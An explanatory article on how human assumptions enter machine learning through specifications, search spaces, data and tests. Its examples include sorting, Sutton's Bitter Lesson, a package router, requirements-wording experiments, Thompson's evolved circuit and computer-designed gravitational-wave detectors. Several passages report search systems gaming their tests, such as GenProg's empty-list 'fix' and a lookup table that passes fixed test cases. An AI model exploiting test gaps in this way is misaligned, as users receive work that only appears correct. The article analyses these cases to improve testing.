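# Human design priors in machine learning: whether specifications and tests constrain learned solutions

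## What specifications, tests and priors are

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error, rather than from rules written by a programmer. People still have to tell the system what they want from it. They can also fix how the result should work inside by choosing its steps, its parts or the known method it follows.

One argument for specifying what a solution must do but not how is that it lets the system search among solutions people would never have written down, and some of what it finds will be new to them. The objection is that the requirements, benchmarks and tests still carry human assumptions about what a solution looks like. A system that has to satisfy them may produce a familiar design, or an unfamiliar one that the tests reject.

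Both positions appear in the literature on algorithms that design neural networks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) argues that people find it hard to think in unfamiliar ways, so the obvious step is to reduce human intervention as far as possible. *An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (2020) is closer to the objection, concluding that automation replaces one set of design decisions with another, since somebody must still choose what to search, how to search it and how to score the candidates.

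### Where human design can enter

A prior, or inductive bias, is any assumption that makes a learner or a search favour some solutions before it has seen evidence. Human priors can enter a learned system through the written requirements, the search space, the training data, and the test or reward.

Written requirements are the most visible route. A specification states what a system must do, and each single condition in it is a requirement. It may also fix how the system does it, whether or not the writer intends that. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2023), a reading for a course on software construction, separates declarative specifications, which give properties of the final outcome, from operational ones, which give a series of steps. The course almost always recommends declarative specifications, partly because operational wording exposes details that nobody meant to promise. For example,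 if a specification says that a function goes down a list until it finds a value, a reader will gather that the search starts at the front and returns the first match, though the writer may have intended neither.

The search space is the set of solutions a method can express. It is the strictest form of prior, because no amount of evidence will lead a method to a solution outside it. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) explain in *Neural Architecture Search* that prior knowledge about what usually works makes the space smaller and the search easier, but also introduces a human bias that may keep the search from finding building blocks beyond current human knowledge. "Architecture" in that title means network architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections in a neural network. Programmers also use the word for software architecture, the division of a program into files, modules, functions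 and interfaces. A person can fix one kind of architecture completely and leave the other open.

Training data reflect the habits of whoever produced them. If a language model learned from human-written code, its training data probably included many versions of the standard sorting methods. When the model is asked to sort, this training acts as a prior, even though it isn't in the requirements. Designers can sometimes avoid this by training without human examples, as they did with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself.

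Last, something has to decide whether a candidate is good. For a finished program, this is usually a test. A behavioural test checks only outputs and effects visible from outside the program. Benchmark builders often derive their tests from a reference solution, a human-written answer to the task, so the tests can end up checking details of that answer that the task doesn't require. Training instead uses a reward, a number that the training procedure tries to raise. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. An assumption built into a reward influences every candidate throughout the search, while one built into a final test affects only which candidates are accepted.

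### A worked example: sorting

MIT's course describes a specification as a region in a space where each point is a possible program. Every program is either inside the region or outside it. The region for the specification "return the same items in ascending order" contains every correct sorting program. It includes quicksort, which picks one item, moves smaller items to one side and larger items to the other, then does the same to each side. It also includes merge sort, which cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, and correct methods that nobody has thought of.

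Adding "use quicksort" makes the specification stronger, in the course's terms, because fewer programs satisfy it. Only quicksort programs now qualify, which excludes merge sort even though it would serve a user who wanted an ordered list just as well.

The programs that pass the tests form a second region, T, in the same space as S, the programs that meet the specification. If the tests were perfect, S and T would be identical, but in practice they only partly overlap. A correct solution that fails the tests is a false rejection (in S but not T), and an incorrect or unwanted solution that passes them is a false acceptance (in T but not S).

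Suppose a test writer had a quicksort in mind and wrote a test that calls a helper function named partition(), which moves items to either side of a chosen value. A correct merge sort fails because it has no such function, and a correct quicksort fails if its helper is named split(). An over-strict test like this one enforces an implementation detail the task never stated. The term follows OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, on coding evaluations; the company's earlier *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* refers to narrow test cases.

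Suppose instead that the test consists of three fixed lists with their sorted versions. This test is purely behavioural, and any correct method passes it. A program that stores the three answers in a lookup table and returns every other list unchanged also passes. The table below compares four programs against the specification and three possible tests.

| Program | Meets the specification | Test that calls partition() | Three fixed non-empty lists | Check that any output is in order |
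|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort with a partition() function | yes | passes | passes | passes |
| Merge sort | yes | fails | passes | passes |
| Lookup table for the three lists | no | fails | passes | fails |
| Program that always returns an empty list | no | fails | fails | passes |

The example in the bottom row is a real case. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution, making variants of the code and keeping those that pass more test cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, recounts how MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a buggy sorting program. The tests measured whether the output was in ascending order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. The tests didn't check that the output contained the same items as the input, presumably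 because no human programmer asked to fix a sort would return nothing. The collection attributes such results to tests that people write with human programmers in mind.

Better tests reduce both kinds of error. A tester can generate thousands of random lists and check that each output is in order and contains exactly the items that went in. These checks rule out the lookup table and the empty list without restricting how the program sorts. They still cover only a sample of inputs, so a program can fail on the others. Leslie Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, objects for a related reason to treating a list of tests as the specification. In *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?*, in Communications of the ACM, he writes that it is very hard to work out from such a list what a program should do in every situation.

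Behavioural tests can also be too strict. Suppose a program must sort people by age, and two of them are forty. The specification doesn't say which of the two comes first. MIT's course calls such a specification underdetermined, because it permits several outputs and the implementer picks one. If the tester records the output of a reference solution and requires an exact match, a correct program that puts the two people in the opposite order fails. The test then enforces a choice made by whoever wrote the reference solution, even though it checks only the program's output.

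A specification that permits many solutions also does nothing to help anyone find the less familiar ones. Lamport remarks that a programmer who knows only bubble sort, a slow method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, will not arrive at a fast sort through any coding discipline. The specification permits merge sort, but the programmer doesn't know it. Leaving out the "how" in the first of the four routes therefore tells us very little about the other three.

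### Why some prior always remains

A system cannot start from nothing, even if its instructions don't say how to do the task and it has no human examples to copy. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no bias cannot generalise, that is, draw any conclusion about cases it has not seen.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of a learner predicting which bowls of oatmeal are tasty. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which gives 2³ = 8 possible bowls. Each bowl is either tasty or not, so 2⁸ = 256 different rules could govern taste. The learner tries six of the bowls and likes none of them. Four of the 256 rules still fit, because each of the two untried bowls could be tasty or not. For each untried bowl, two of the four rules label it tasty and two label it not tasty.

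The tie would appear with any numbers. For any unseen bowl, each rule that fits the evidence can be paired with another that differs from it only on that bowl, so the rules that fit always split evenly. Only an assumption breaks the tie. Suppose the learner considers only rules in which taste depends on a single feature. The six bad bowls include hot and cold, bright and dull, and reeking and odourless ones, so the learner predicts that the last two are bad as well. That prediction depends on the restriction as much as on the six bowls.

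Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a broader result, the best known of the "no free lunch" theorems. In its simplest setting, there are finitely many possible instances and two labels, and a learner's error is the share of instances outside its training sample that it labels wrongly. When that error is averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2, the same as guessing. In the oatmeal example, whatever a learner predicts for the last two bowls, it gets both right under one of the four rules, one right under two of them, and neither right under the fourth.

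The result also applies to absurd methods. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back some data and picks the method that does best on them. Anti-cross-validation picks the method that does worst, yet it performs equally well under the uniform average.

Giving every labelling equal weight is a very strong assumption, and most replies dispute it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified it, and that it amounts to assuming learning is impossible, since the label of a new case would be a coin toss however many cases came before. They keep a weaker claim that requires no averaging: no learner is universal, because for any algorithm that maps data to conclusions, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Some learners may still be far better than others in the situations that occur.

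*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence about which situations occur. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. Almost all strings, however, can't be compressed much. For a string of n coin tosses, the chance that some program at least k bits shorter can output it is at most 2^(1−k), or about one in half a million for k = 20. A uniform average over datasets is therefore an average over noise. Real datasets compress well, and Goldblum and colleagues could rule out with very high confidence that the labels in standard image collections were drawn uniformly at random.

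They also found that neural networks favour simple data in the same way. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and used the images to train networks designed for photographs. The networks did well even though the tables have no spatial structure for them to use. Untrained language models with random weights produced simple repetitive sequences far more often than chance would, and trained models showed this tendency even more strongly.

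Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the uniform distribution over problems as a mathematical tool and accepts that problems need not be equally probable. An algorithm's expected performance is the sum, over all possible problems, of its performance on each problem multiplied by that problem's probability. He therefore argues that unequal probabilities are not enough to show that any particular algorithm is favoured. Wolpert adds that scientists' universal preference for cross-validation is itself a prior, and that contests with hidden test data depend on it.

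The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Goldblum and colleagues describe a learner with one broad prior, a preference for simplicity, that suits many problems at once. They reject the inference that each problem needs a bias tailored to it by hand. Neither Mitchell's argument nor Wolpert's theorem shows that the remaining prior must resemble human solutions. A preference for short programs, for example, doesn't specify how to play Go. However, people chose the networks that have this preference, and Goldblum and colleagues credit the design of the network architecture, more than the training procedure, with making solutions that generalise easy to find.

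### The bitter lesson

The best-known general argument against building human knowledge into AI systems is Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He argues that researchers plan as though their computing power were fixed, in which case building in what they know about a field is one of the few ways to improve performance. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a slightly longer period than a typical project, methods that can use more of it overtake the rest. He names two such methods, search and learning.

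Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks displaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by hand. Sutton concedes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but he argues that the benefit later levels off and the knowledge gets in the way of further progress.

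The four histories concern performance, and Sutton does not claim that the winning systems found solutions humans had never used. A speech recogniser can make fewer errors without doing anything that would surprise a linguist. Chess researchers did complain that brute-force search was not how people played, but they were objecting to the method, and the moves may or may not have been new. Sutton mentions discovery only near the end, where he says he wants "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". That is a goal for research, and the four histories do not show that anyone has met it.

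He still leaves a role for human design. He writes that modern vision networks keep certain invariances and convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. He also wants people to keep building the "meta-methods" that do the searching. The essay doesn't discuss who sets the measure of success, perhaps because his examples hardly raise the question. In chess, for example, the rules determine who won. Many tasks have no built-in measure of success, and for those the choice of test can matter as much as the choice of method.

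### Four questions for each case

A system that isn't told how to solve a problem may or may not find a new solution, so each system has to be examined separately. Four questions make the cases comparable. What human design did people remove? What human design remained in the requirements, search space, data or test? What did the system find? Who or what decided that it counted as a solution?

The researchers gave GenProg no instructions on how to repair the sorting program. They kept the faulty human-written program as the starting point, along with a set of human-written tests. GenProg found a program that returns an empty list, which passed the tests but was not what people wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that in episodes of this kind, the researchers changed the scoring or banned the trick, and evolution then produced programs that worked.

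## Requirements for a package router, and experiments on how requirements steer designers

The sorting examples rest on the assumption that the specification can be finished before anyone chooses a method. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) argue that this order isn't always possible. They respond to claims that a specification should be complete before implementation begins, and give two reasons why the two activities have to overlap.

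One reason is that the available technology may force a change to the specification. Their example is a stack, a store in which a program adds and removes items only at the top. Suppose the specification lets a program add an item at any time. If the programmer builds the stack as a linked list, in which each item points to the next, it can grow until the computer runs out of memory. But if the programmer uses an array, a block of storage that often has a fixed size, the stack has a maximum depth. The specification is then false, so someone has to add the limit to it and decide what happens when the stack is full.

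The other reason is that an implementation choice may suggest something worth adding to the specification. A programmer who needs a search command for a text editor might reuse an existing pattern-matching routine. If that routine accepts wild cards, symbols that stand for any text, the search command can offer them too, and the specification grows to include them. Nobody had asked for this feature, but it came from another programmer's earlier work, so it was still a familiar human design.

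### The package router

Swartout and Balzer develop both points through the specification of a controller for a package router, a machine that sorts packages into bins by destination. Each package arrives at the source, where the machine reads its destination. Pipes and switches branch out from the source like a tree, with the bins at the ends. The controller has to set the switches so that each package slides into the right bin. *Tools for Specification Validation and Understanding* (Balzer, Cohen and Swartout, 1983) specifies a simplified version with one switch and two bins in Gist, a formal specification language from the University of Southern California.

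The goal is purely behavioural, in that every box must end up at its destination. The specification leaves open how the controller decides when to turn a switch, but it fixes the machine's layout and permits only three actions: inserting a box at the source, moving a box one stage onward, and setting a switch. It also includes the physical restriction that the controller cannot set a switch while a box is inside it.

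The table shows the effect of that restriction on two boxes, A bound for bin 1 and B bound for bin 2, when the switch starts out pointing to bin 1. The middle column follows a test sequence that Balzer and colleagues give. In the right-hand column, B catches up with A at step 4.

| Step | Boxes far enough apart | Boxes too close together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A enters the source | A enters the source |
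| 2 | A moves into the switch | A moves into the switch |
| 3 | B enters the source | B enters the source |
| 4 | A drops into bin 1 | B moves into the switch behind A |
| 5 | The controller turns the switch to bin 2 | The controller cannot turn the switch |
| 6 | B moves into the switch | A drops into bin 1 |
| 7 | B drops into bin 2 | B drops into bin 1, the wrong bin |

No program could route box B correctly in the right-hand column. From step 2 until B leaves, the switch always has a box in it, so both boxes go the same way. If packages slide at speeds the controller cannot change, some will bunch up like this, and the machine cannot meet the requirement that every box reach its own bin.

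The person writing the specification then has to accept either a weaker guarantee or a slower machine. The new version could require correct sorting only for packages that stay a minimum distance apart. It could instead require the source to wait briefly before releasing each package, which slows the machine down, though a package with the same destination as the one before it could skip the wait. A third version could allow some misrouted packages and require the machine to report them.

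All of these depend on the choice of pipes and switches. The minimum distance depends on how quickly a switch turns and how much packages drift together on the way down, and nobody can know either before choosing the hardware. Postal workers carrying parcels to the bins by hand would not need a rule about spacing at a switch. But once the rule is in the specification, anyone who proposes a different sorting machine has to explain how it satisfies a condition written for the old one.

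The example supports the conclusion that people cannot complete some specifications until they have begun the design, because only the design reveals what is achievable. It does not show that every requirement contains a hidden design. The original goal, that each box end up in its own bin, mentions no switch and would suit the postal workers equally well. It was unachievable on this machine, but it was not biased towards it. The sorting specification, "return the same items in ascending order", needs no such revision for any list that fits in memory. Swartout and Balzer's two arguments concern what implementation *may* do to a specification, which is a weaker claim than "inevitable" in their title implies.

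### What a system should do, and how

The opposing ideal is that a specification should describe what a system does and not how it does it. MIT's course on software construction teaches a version of this ideal by preferring declarative specifications. The main practical argument is that this keeps the parts of a program independent. If the users of a component rely only on its specified behaviour, a programmer can replace its implementation with a better one without changing anything else.

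Swartout and Balzer were sympathetic to this ideal. The Gist language, which both worked on, lets a specifier write "insert a box" without choosing which box, and any box that breaks no other rule will do. Balzer and colleagues say this freedom saves specifiers from having to "overspecify" behaviour. Swartout and Balzer objected instead to settling all of the "what" first and never revising it.

The restriction on the package router's switch is a fact about the machine, so a specification can list it as an assumption: if packages arrive with at least a specified gap between them, each one reaches its bin. This is consistent with the ideal, because the requirement is still about behaviour and programmers may still write the controller in any way they like. But it only works once somebody knows the fact, so it doesn't help a person writing requirements for a machine that nobody has built. Swartout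 and Balzer had that situation in mind when they said that specification and implementation must overlap.

The dispute is also hard to settle because the line between "what" and "how" depends on the reader. The postal service wants sorted parcels, and a tree of pipes is one possible way to sort them. But the pipes are already installed when the programmer is hired to write the controller, so to the programmer they are part of the problem. The same sentence about switches can therefore be an unwanted design decision in one document and a statement of fact in another. It helps to ask which designs a requirement excludes, and whether the person who wanted the system would have minded getting one of them.

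Berry and Wing (1984) suggest that the order of work may matter less than either side supposed. Teams had produced good software both by writing a specification first and by building a prototype first. In both methods, the final implementation is the second time that people think carefully about the problem, and Berry and Wing propose that this may explain more of the success than anything else in the methods. The disagreement has continued, and Berry, Lucena and colleagues, in *Scope Determined (D) Versus Scope Determining (G) Requirements*, describe a belief that a complete requirements specification should precede all code, and a common complaint that new requirements never stop coming.

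### Experiments with "might" and "shall"

In the package router, a design changes a specification. Requirements can also influence designs by changing what their readers think of. Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve (2014) tested this in a randomised experiment on software design in *Requirements fixation*. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019) reanalysed the data and added a second experiment in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*.

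The participants had an hour to design a health and fitness app on paper, using templates with blank phone screens. Everyone received the same 25 items in the same order. The researchers called the items ideas in one version ("The system might measure calorie intake") and requirements in the other ("The system shall measure calorie intake"). The second experiment compared the ideas with requirements sorted into five priority levels, which seven experienced colleagues had helped to set.

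The first experiment had 42 postgraduates in management or engineering at Lancaster University, and the second had 34 in information processing at the University of Oulu in Finland. Each participant received one version at random. The researchers predicted that more formal wording would make the designs less original and more practical.

Two judges scored each design from 1 to 5 for originality, meaning that similar apps didn't already have it, and for practicality, meaning that it was straightforward and suited to actual use. They discussed the two terms and graded three designs together, then worked separately, and a third judge settled disagreements. In the first experiment, the two judges agreed on the originality of 34 of the 42 designs and the practicality of 36. One judge, Mohanani, knew the hypothesis, though the researchers had removed identifying details and shuffled the designs.

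The table gives the results. The effect size is Cliff's delta, which compares every design in one group with every design in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the requirements design scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower, so it runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no difference.

| Experiment and score | Mean, ideas | Mean, requirements | Cliff's delta (95% confidence interval) |
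|---|---|---|---|
| One, originality | 3.43 | 2.67 | −0.49 (−0.74 to −0.13) |
| One, practicality | 2.52 | 3.48 | 0.41 (0.06 to 0.67) |
| Two, originality | 3.06 | 2.06 | −0.43 (−0.71 to −0.05) |
| Two, practicality | 1.94 | 3.12 | 0.46 (0.07 to 0.73) |

The published originality grades from the first experiment allow 21 × 21 = 441 pairs. The ideas design scored higher in 289 of them (66%), lower in 69 (16%), and tied in the rest. All four differences are statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but the intervals are wide, so the true effects could be anywhere from slight to very large.

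Mohanani and colleagues also pooled the two experiments and found that originality fell as the framing became more structured, from ideas to requirements to prioritised requirements. This comparison is weaker than the others because it compares students in England with students in Finland, and the two experiments used different judges. The two groups given the "ideas" framing worked from the same document, yet the Finnish group scored lower on both measures. The researchers treat the pooled result as exploratory and recommend a single experiment with all three framings.

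### Why the wording might matter

The researchers' explanation is "requirements fixation", a tendency to rely heavily on anything labelled a requirement and so explore less. Participants given requirements rated the list as more important to their designs than those given ideas, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 in the first experiment and 4 against 2 in the second.

Allowing for these ratings only slightly weakened the link between wording and originality, with the correlation going from −0.430 to −0.400, so fixation as measured explained little of the loss of originality. The ratings accounted for more of the gain in practicality, a result the researchers had no theoretical reason to expect. They measured fixation with a single unvalidated question, which may have been too crude.

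A simpler explanation is that the two documents ask for different things. Mohanani and colleagues treat "might" and "shall" as two ways of presenting identical content. Read literally, though, "shall measure calorie intake" excludes every app that doesn't count calories. Participants given the "might" version were free to drop items and add others. The 25 items also came from existing fitness apps, so a participant who included all of them would produce something close to an existing app and lose marks for originality. On this account, participants given the "shall" version were following a stricter specification, not showing a bias. The originality and practicality scores can't separate this explanation from fixation.

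The experiments don't show how the wording has its effect, as Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint of a follow-up, *How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering* (2021). To investigate this, they had 42 software designers work in 21 pairs and transcribed their conversations.

The samples also limit the findings. The participants were student volunteers with at least a year of experience in software development, and only 14 of the 42 at Lancaster had a background in software engineering. Mohanani and colleagues cite earlier research in which expert designers were more sceptical of the constraints they were given, regardless of framing, so the effect may be smaller among professionals. The task was to design the interface of a phone app, and the researchers caution against extending the results to aeronautical software or other systems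 with many legal and technical constraints. Nobody built the apps, and a good design can still lead to a poor program.

Mohanani and colleagues propose using the word "requirement" only for items that are both important and well supported by evidence. They do not suggest renaming all requirements as ideas, because the formal wording produced more practical designs, which many projects need.

These experiments tested people, so they are not evidence about how a machine-learning system responds to requirements. In some systems, such as the program-repair system GenProg, the effect could not arise in this form. GenProg worked from test results, so rewording a requirement would not have affected it unless someone also changed the tests. A coding agent that builds a program from a written description processes the wording, and it may have learned from human documents in which "shall" marks an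 obligation. To find out whether "shall" makes its designs more conventional, researchers could give models the same list of requirements in both wordings and have judges score the designs without knowing which wording produced them.

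## A circuit evolved without a clock

Some searches, like GenProg's, use scores instead of written requirements. Adrian Thompson's 1996 paper *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* describes a circuit that a computer at the University of Sussex designed this way, by trial and error on a real chip.

Thompson left out two features that engineers put into nearly every digital circuit, a clock and a division into modules. A clock is a signal that ticks at a fixed rate. Components pass on their results at the ticks, so each has time to settle before another uses its output. Modules are parts that each do one job and affect the others only through a few known connections.

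### Why engineers use clocks and modules

Thompson argued that both features exist to make circuits manageable for human designers. Without them, a designer working on paper would need equations for the electrical and magnetic interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon. Nobody can design that way, so engineers break a circuit into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts interact, and combine them into larger parts under the same rules.

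An evolutionary search changes a circuit and measures the result, so it doesn't have to predict what the circuit will do. Thompson concluded that the search could work without the restrictions, and could then use physical effects that they normally rule out.

### From a string of bits to a circuit

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and wiring a user can change by writing to the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of a 64 × 64 grid. Each cell receives signals from its four neighbours and combines two or three of them with a simple logical function. On each side, the cell sends out either the result of the function or the signal arriving from one of the other three sides. Two bits per side are enough to choose among these four options.

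Each cell is described by 18 bits, and the whole corner by 1,800. No setting can damage the chip, so the search could try any of the 2^1800 possible strings. That number has more than 500 digits.

The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, because the circuit could have counted ticks during each cycle of the tone, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds in under 5 nanoseconds, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. Thompson recalls that many people thought the task impossible.

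The search used a genetic algorithm, which began with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the chip and scored it. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The algorithm bred the other 49 from parent strings, which were more likely to be picked if they had high scores. It sometimes combined parts of two parents, and it changed an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

To get a score, each circuit received ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each burst to give a reading, and the readings went into this formula:

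fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

The score is high when the average output differs greatly between the two tones. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so it doesn't matter which tone produces 5 volts. Thompson deliberately left this open because a search is more likely to succeed when more solutions count. At generation 1,100, the best circuit gave the high output for the 1 kHz tone, but the final circuit gave it for the 10 kHz tone.

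Thompson adjusted the constants k₁ and k₂ (to 1/30730.746 and 1/30527.973) so that a circuit that only copied its input to its output would score zero. When both were set to 1, such circuits earned a little credit because the integrator responded slightly differently to the two tones, and the search got stuck on these useless circuits. An earlier scoring method, which recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had also failed. Thompson stresses that a score has to reward very small improvements.

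Human design entered this experiment by three of the four routes, all except training data. Thompson wrote the requirement and the score, fixed the positions of the input and output, and allowed connections only between neighbouring cells. Engineers had designed the chip itself for digital logic.

### What evolved

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task, and the best produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best circuit roughly copied its input. By generation 2,550 the output had waveforms that, Thompson writes, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The cells were now acting as amplifiers with intermediate voltages, rather than as logic gates, which are either on or off. The output looked right on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three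 weeks.

The final circuit had many feedback loops and no evident modules. To find out which cells it needed, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, froze its output at 0 or 1, and undid the change if performance fell. By his count, the circuit used 32 of the 100 cells.

Some cells affected the circuit's behaviour even though they had no connected path to the output. Freezing one in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay. Freezing another, in the bottom-right, badly damaged performance, although no other part of the circuit received the result of its function. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

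Later tests suggested that the unconnected cells affected the circuit's timing. They lay on or beside signal paths whose delays were critical, and changing those delays in a simulation had a similar effect. However, neither the simulation nor a copy of the circuit made from separate chips could distinguish the tones, and the core of the timing mechanism remained unexplained.

This is strong evidence that a search can find a solution outside human practice, since the circuit broke rules that digital designers follow and used effects that their models leave out. The evidence that the circuit was more efficient than a human design is weaker. Thompson thought a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same problem, but he had no human design to compare it with, and he admitted that a "genius" might prove him wrong.

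### One chip in one room

During evolution, the chip's temperature stayed within about 5°C of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. The output for the 10 kHz tone kept dropping briefly to 0 volts when the chip was hot, and the output for the 1 kHz tone kept jumping briefly to 5 volts when it was cold. With no clock, the circuit's only time reference was the behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

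The best circuit's score also fell by about 7% when Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. Another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit again performed worse on another chip of the same model.

The test had covered one chip in one room, so the circuit could depend on both. It could rely on any effect that held steady throughout the test without lowering its score. Thompson hadn't chosen the laboratory's range of temperatures, but it became part of the test.

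Whether this counts as a false acceptance depends on the specification. If the circuit only had to separate the tones on that chip at those temperatures, it succeeded, and Thompson says nobody could reasonably expect more. If the aim was a design that would work on any chip of that model, the test accepted a circuit that didn't meet that aim.

The circuit did generalise to new frequencies. It had received only two, yet it gave a steady, correct output for every frequency tested below about 1.6 kHz and above about 4.5 kHz. No one could have predicted from the fitness score alone that the circuit would work at new frequencies but not at cooler temperatures.

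The temperature results also complicate Thompson's argument about clocks. A clock helps people reason about a circuit, but it also lets the circuit tolerate small differences in component speed, because all the components have settled by the next tick. Leaving out the clock gave the search more freedom but removed a source of robustness.

Thompson proposed testing circuits for robustness instead of imposing design rules. He planned to use about ten FPGAs from separate manufacturing batches, hold them at different temperatures with heat pumps, and vary the supply voltage. Each candidate would run on all of them and be scored on how well it worked across all the conditions. The chips could run in parallel, so using several would not lengthen the search.

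Thompson took this approach of testing under several conditions in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Silva and Floriano's student slides on the later experiment, *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, list the same two tones as the task, with robustness as an additional requirement.

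A requirement of this kind still concerns only behaviour, so it allows any design that copes with the chosen conditions. Somebody has to choose those conditions, and in 1996 Thompson acknowledged that no experiment could expose the circuits to every combination of chip, temperature and voltage. He hoped that a general circuit would be easier to evolve than one specialised to every condition in the test.

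Circuits evolved for a different task also depended on the particular chip. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes a search for FPGA circuits that switch their output on and off at a target frequency. The frequencies of the evolved circuits varied with the temperature and the piece of silicon. The circuits also met the target by running at a multiple of it. A measurement that samples the output too rarely can register the faster oscillation as the slower one.

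### Gravitational-wave detectors designed by computer

Thompson's chip contained physical effects that nobody had listed. Designs found in a simulator can use only the effects that people have programmed, and they may fail because of effects that were left out. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in Physical Review X in 2025) describes a simulator search for instruments that detect gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes.

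Each detector at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, splits a laser beam between two perpendicular 4 km arms. A passing wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, and the instrument measures the difference when the beams recombine. Physicists had already used computers to tune such designs, for example by adjusting the laser power or mirror reflectivity. Krenn and colleagues wanted to use them to search possible layouts as well.

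The search started from a general layout, a square grid of cells. In each cell, four mirrors surround either a beam splitter or a device that routes light differently depending on its direction. Light enters on three sides of the grid and reaches a detector on the fourth. A mirror that lets all light through has no effect, so the search could remove a part by changing a number, and could turn one layout into another by adjusting numbers gradually. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and a 5 × 5 grid has 463.

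The objective was sensitivity across a chosen band of frequencies, meaning a strong response to a gravitational wave relative to the noise. The score also penalised laser power that would distort the optics or overwhelm the detector. The program ran about 1,000 optimisations in parallel, started more often from promising designs, and removed parts that made no difference. The search took roughly 1.5 million hours of processor time.

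As a baseline, Krenn and colleagues used Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO design, and tuned more than 50 of its settings separately for each band. If this tuning came close to the best Voyager can do, a design that beats the tuned Voyager should owe its advantage to its layout. The table gives the largest improvement in sensitivity over this baseline.

| Target | Frequency band | Designs that beat tuned Voyager | Largest improvement |
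|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 20–5,000 Hz | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 39 | 5.3 times |

The rows add up to 59 designs, although the paper elsewhere gives the total as 50. The average improvement across a band is smaller than the largest improvement within it, and is 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers. A detector 4.1 times as sensitive can observe sources 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space 4.1³ ≈ 69 times as large, so it could observe up to about 69 times as many mergers.

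Most of the designs that Krenn and colleagues examined send light into the arms from the far ends and place a beam splitter at the corner. The general-purpose design does this with two 36-watt lasers, whereas Voyager uses one 152-watt laser. Krenn and colleagues note in the paper's appendix that the arrangement resembles one that the physicist Ronald Drever first proposed decades earlier, although the group's web page, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, advertises "designs no expert had imagined". The supernova design is more plausibly new. Its 10-gram mirrors move under the pressure of light to amplify the signal about a thousandfold with little extra noise, which Krenn and colleagues describe as a new generalisation of a known effect.

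People had also chosen the components the search could use: lasers, mirrors, beam splitters, light-routing devices, sources of specially prepared low-noise light, and one standard method of detection. The limits on those components followed Voyager's, including a maximum length of 4 km. The list ruled out detectors that relied on other kinds of optics. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, a 2026 talk on the same line of research, Klimesch says that AI-based design has "biases distinct from those of human experts", which is a weaker claim than saying it has no biases.

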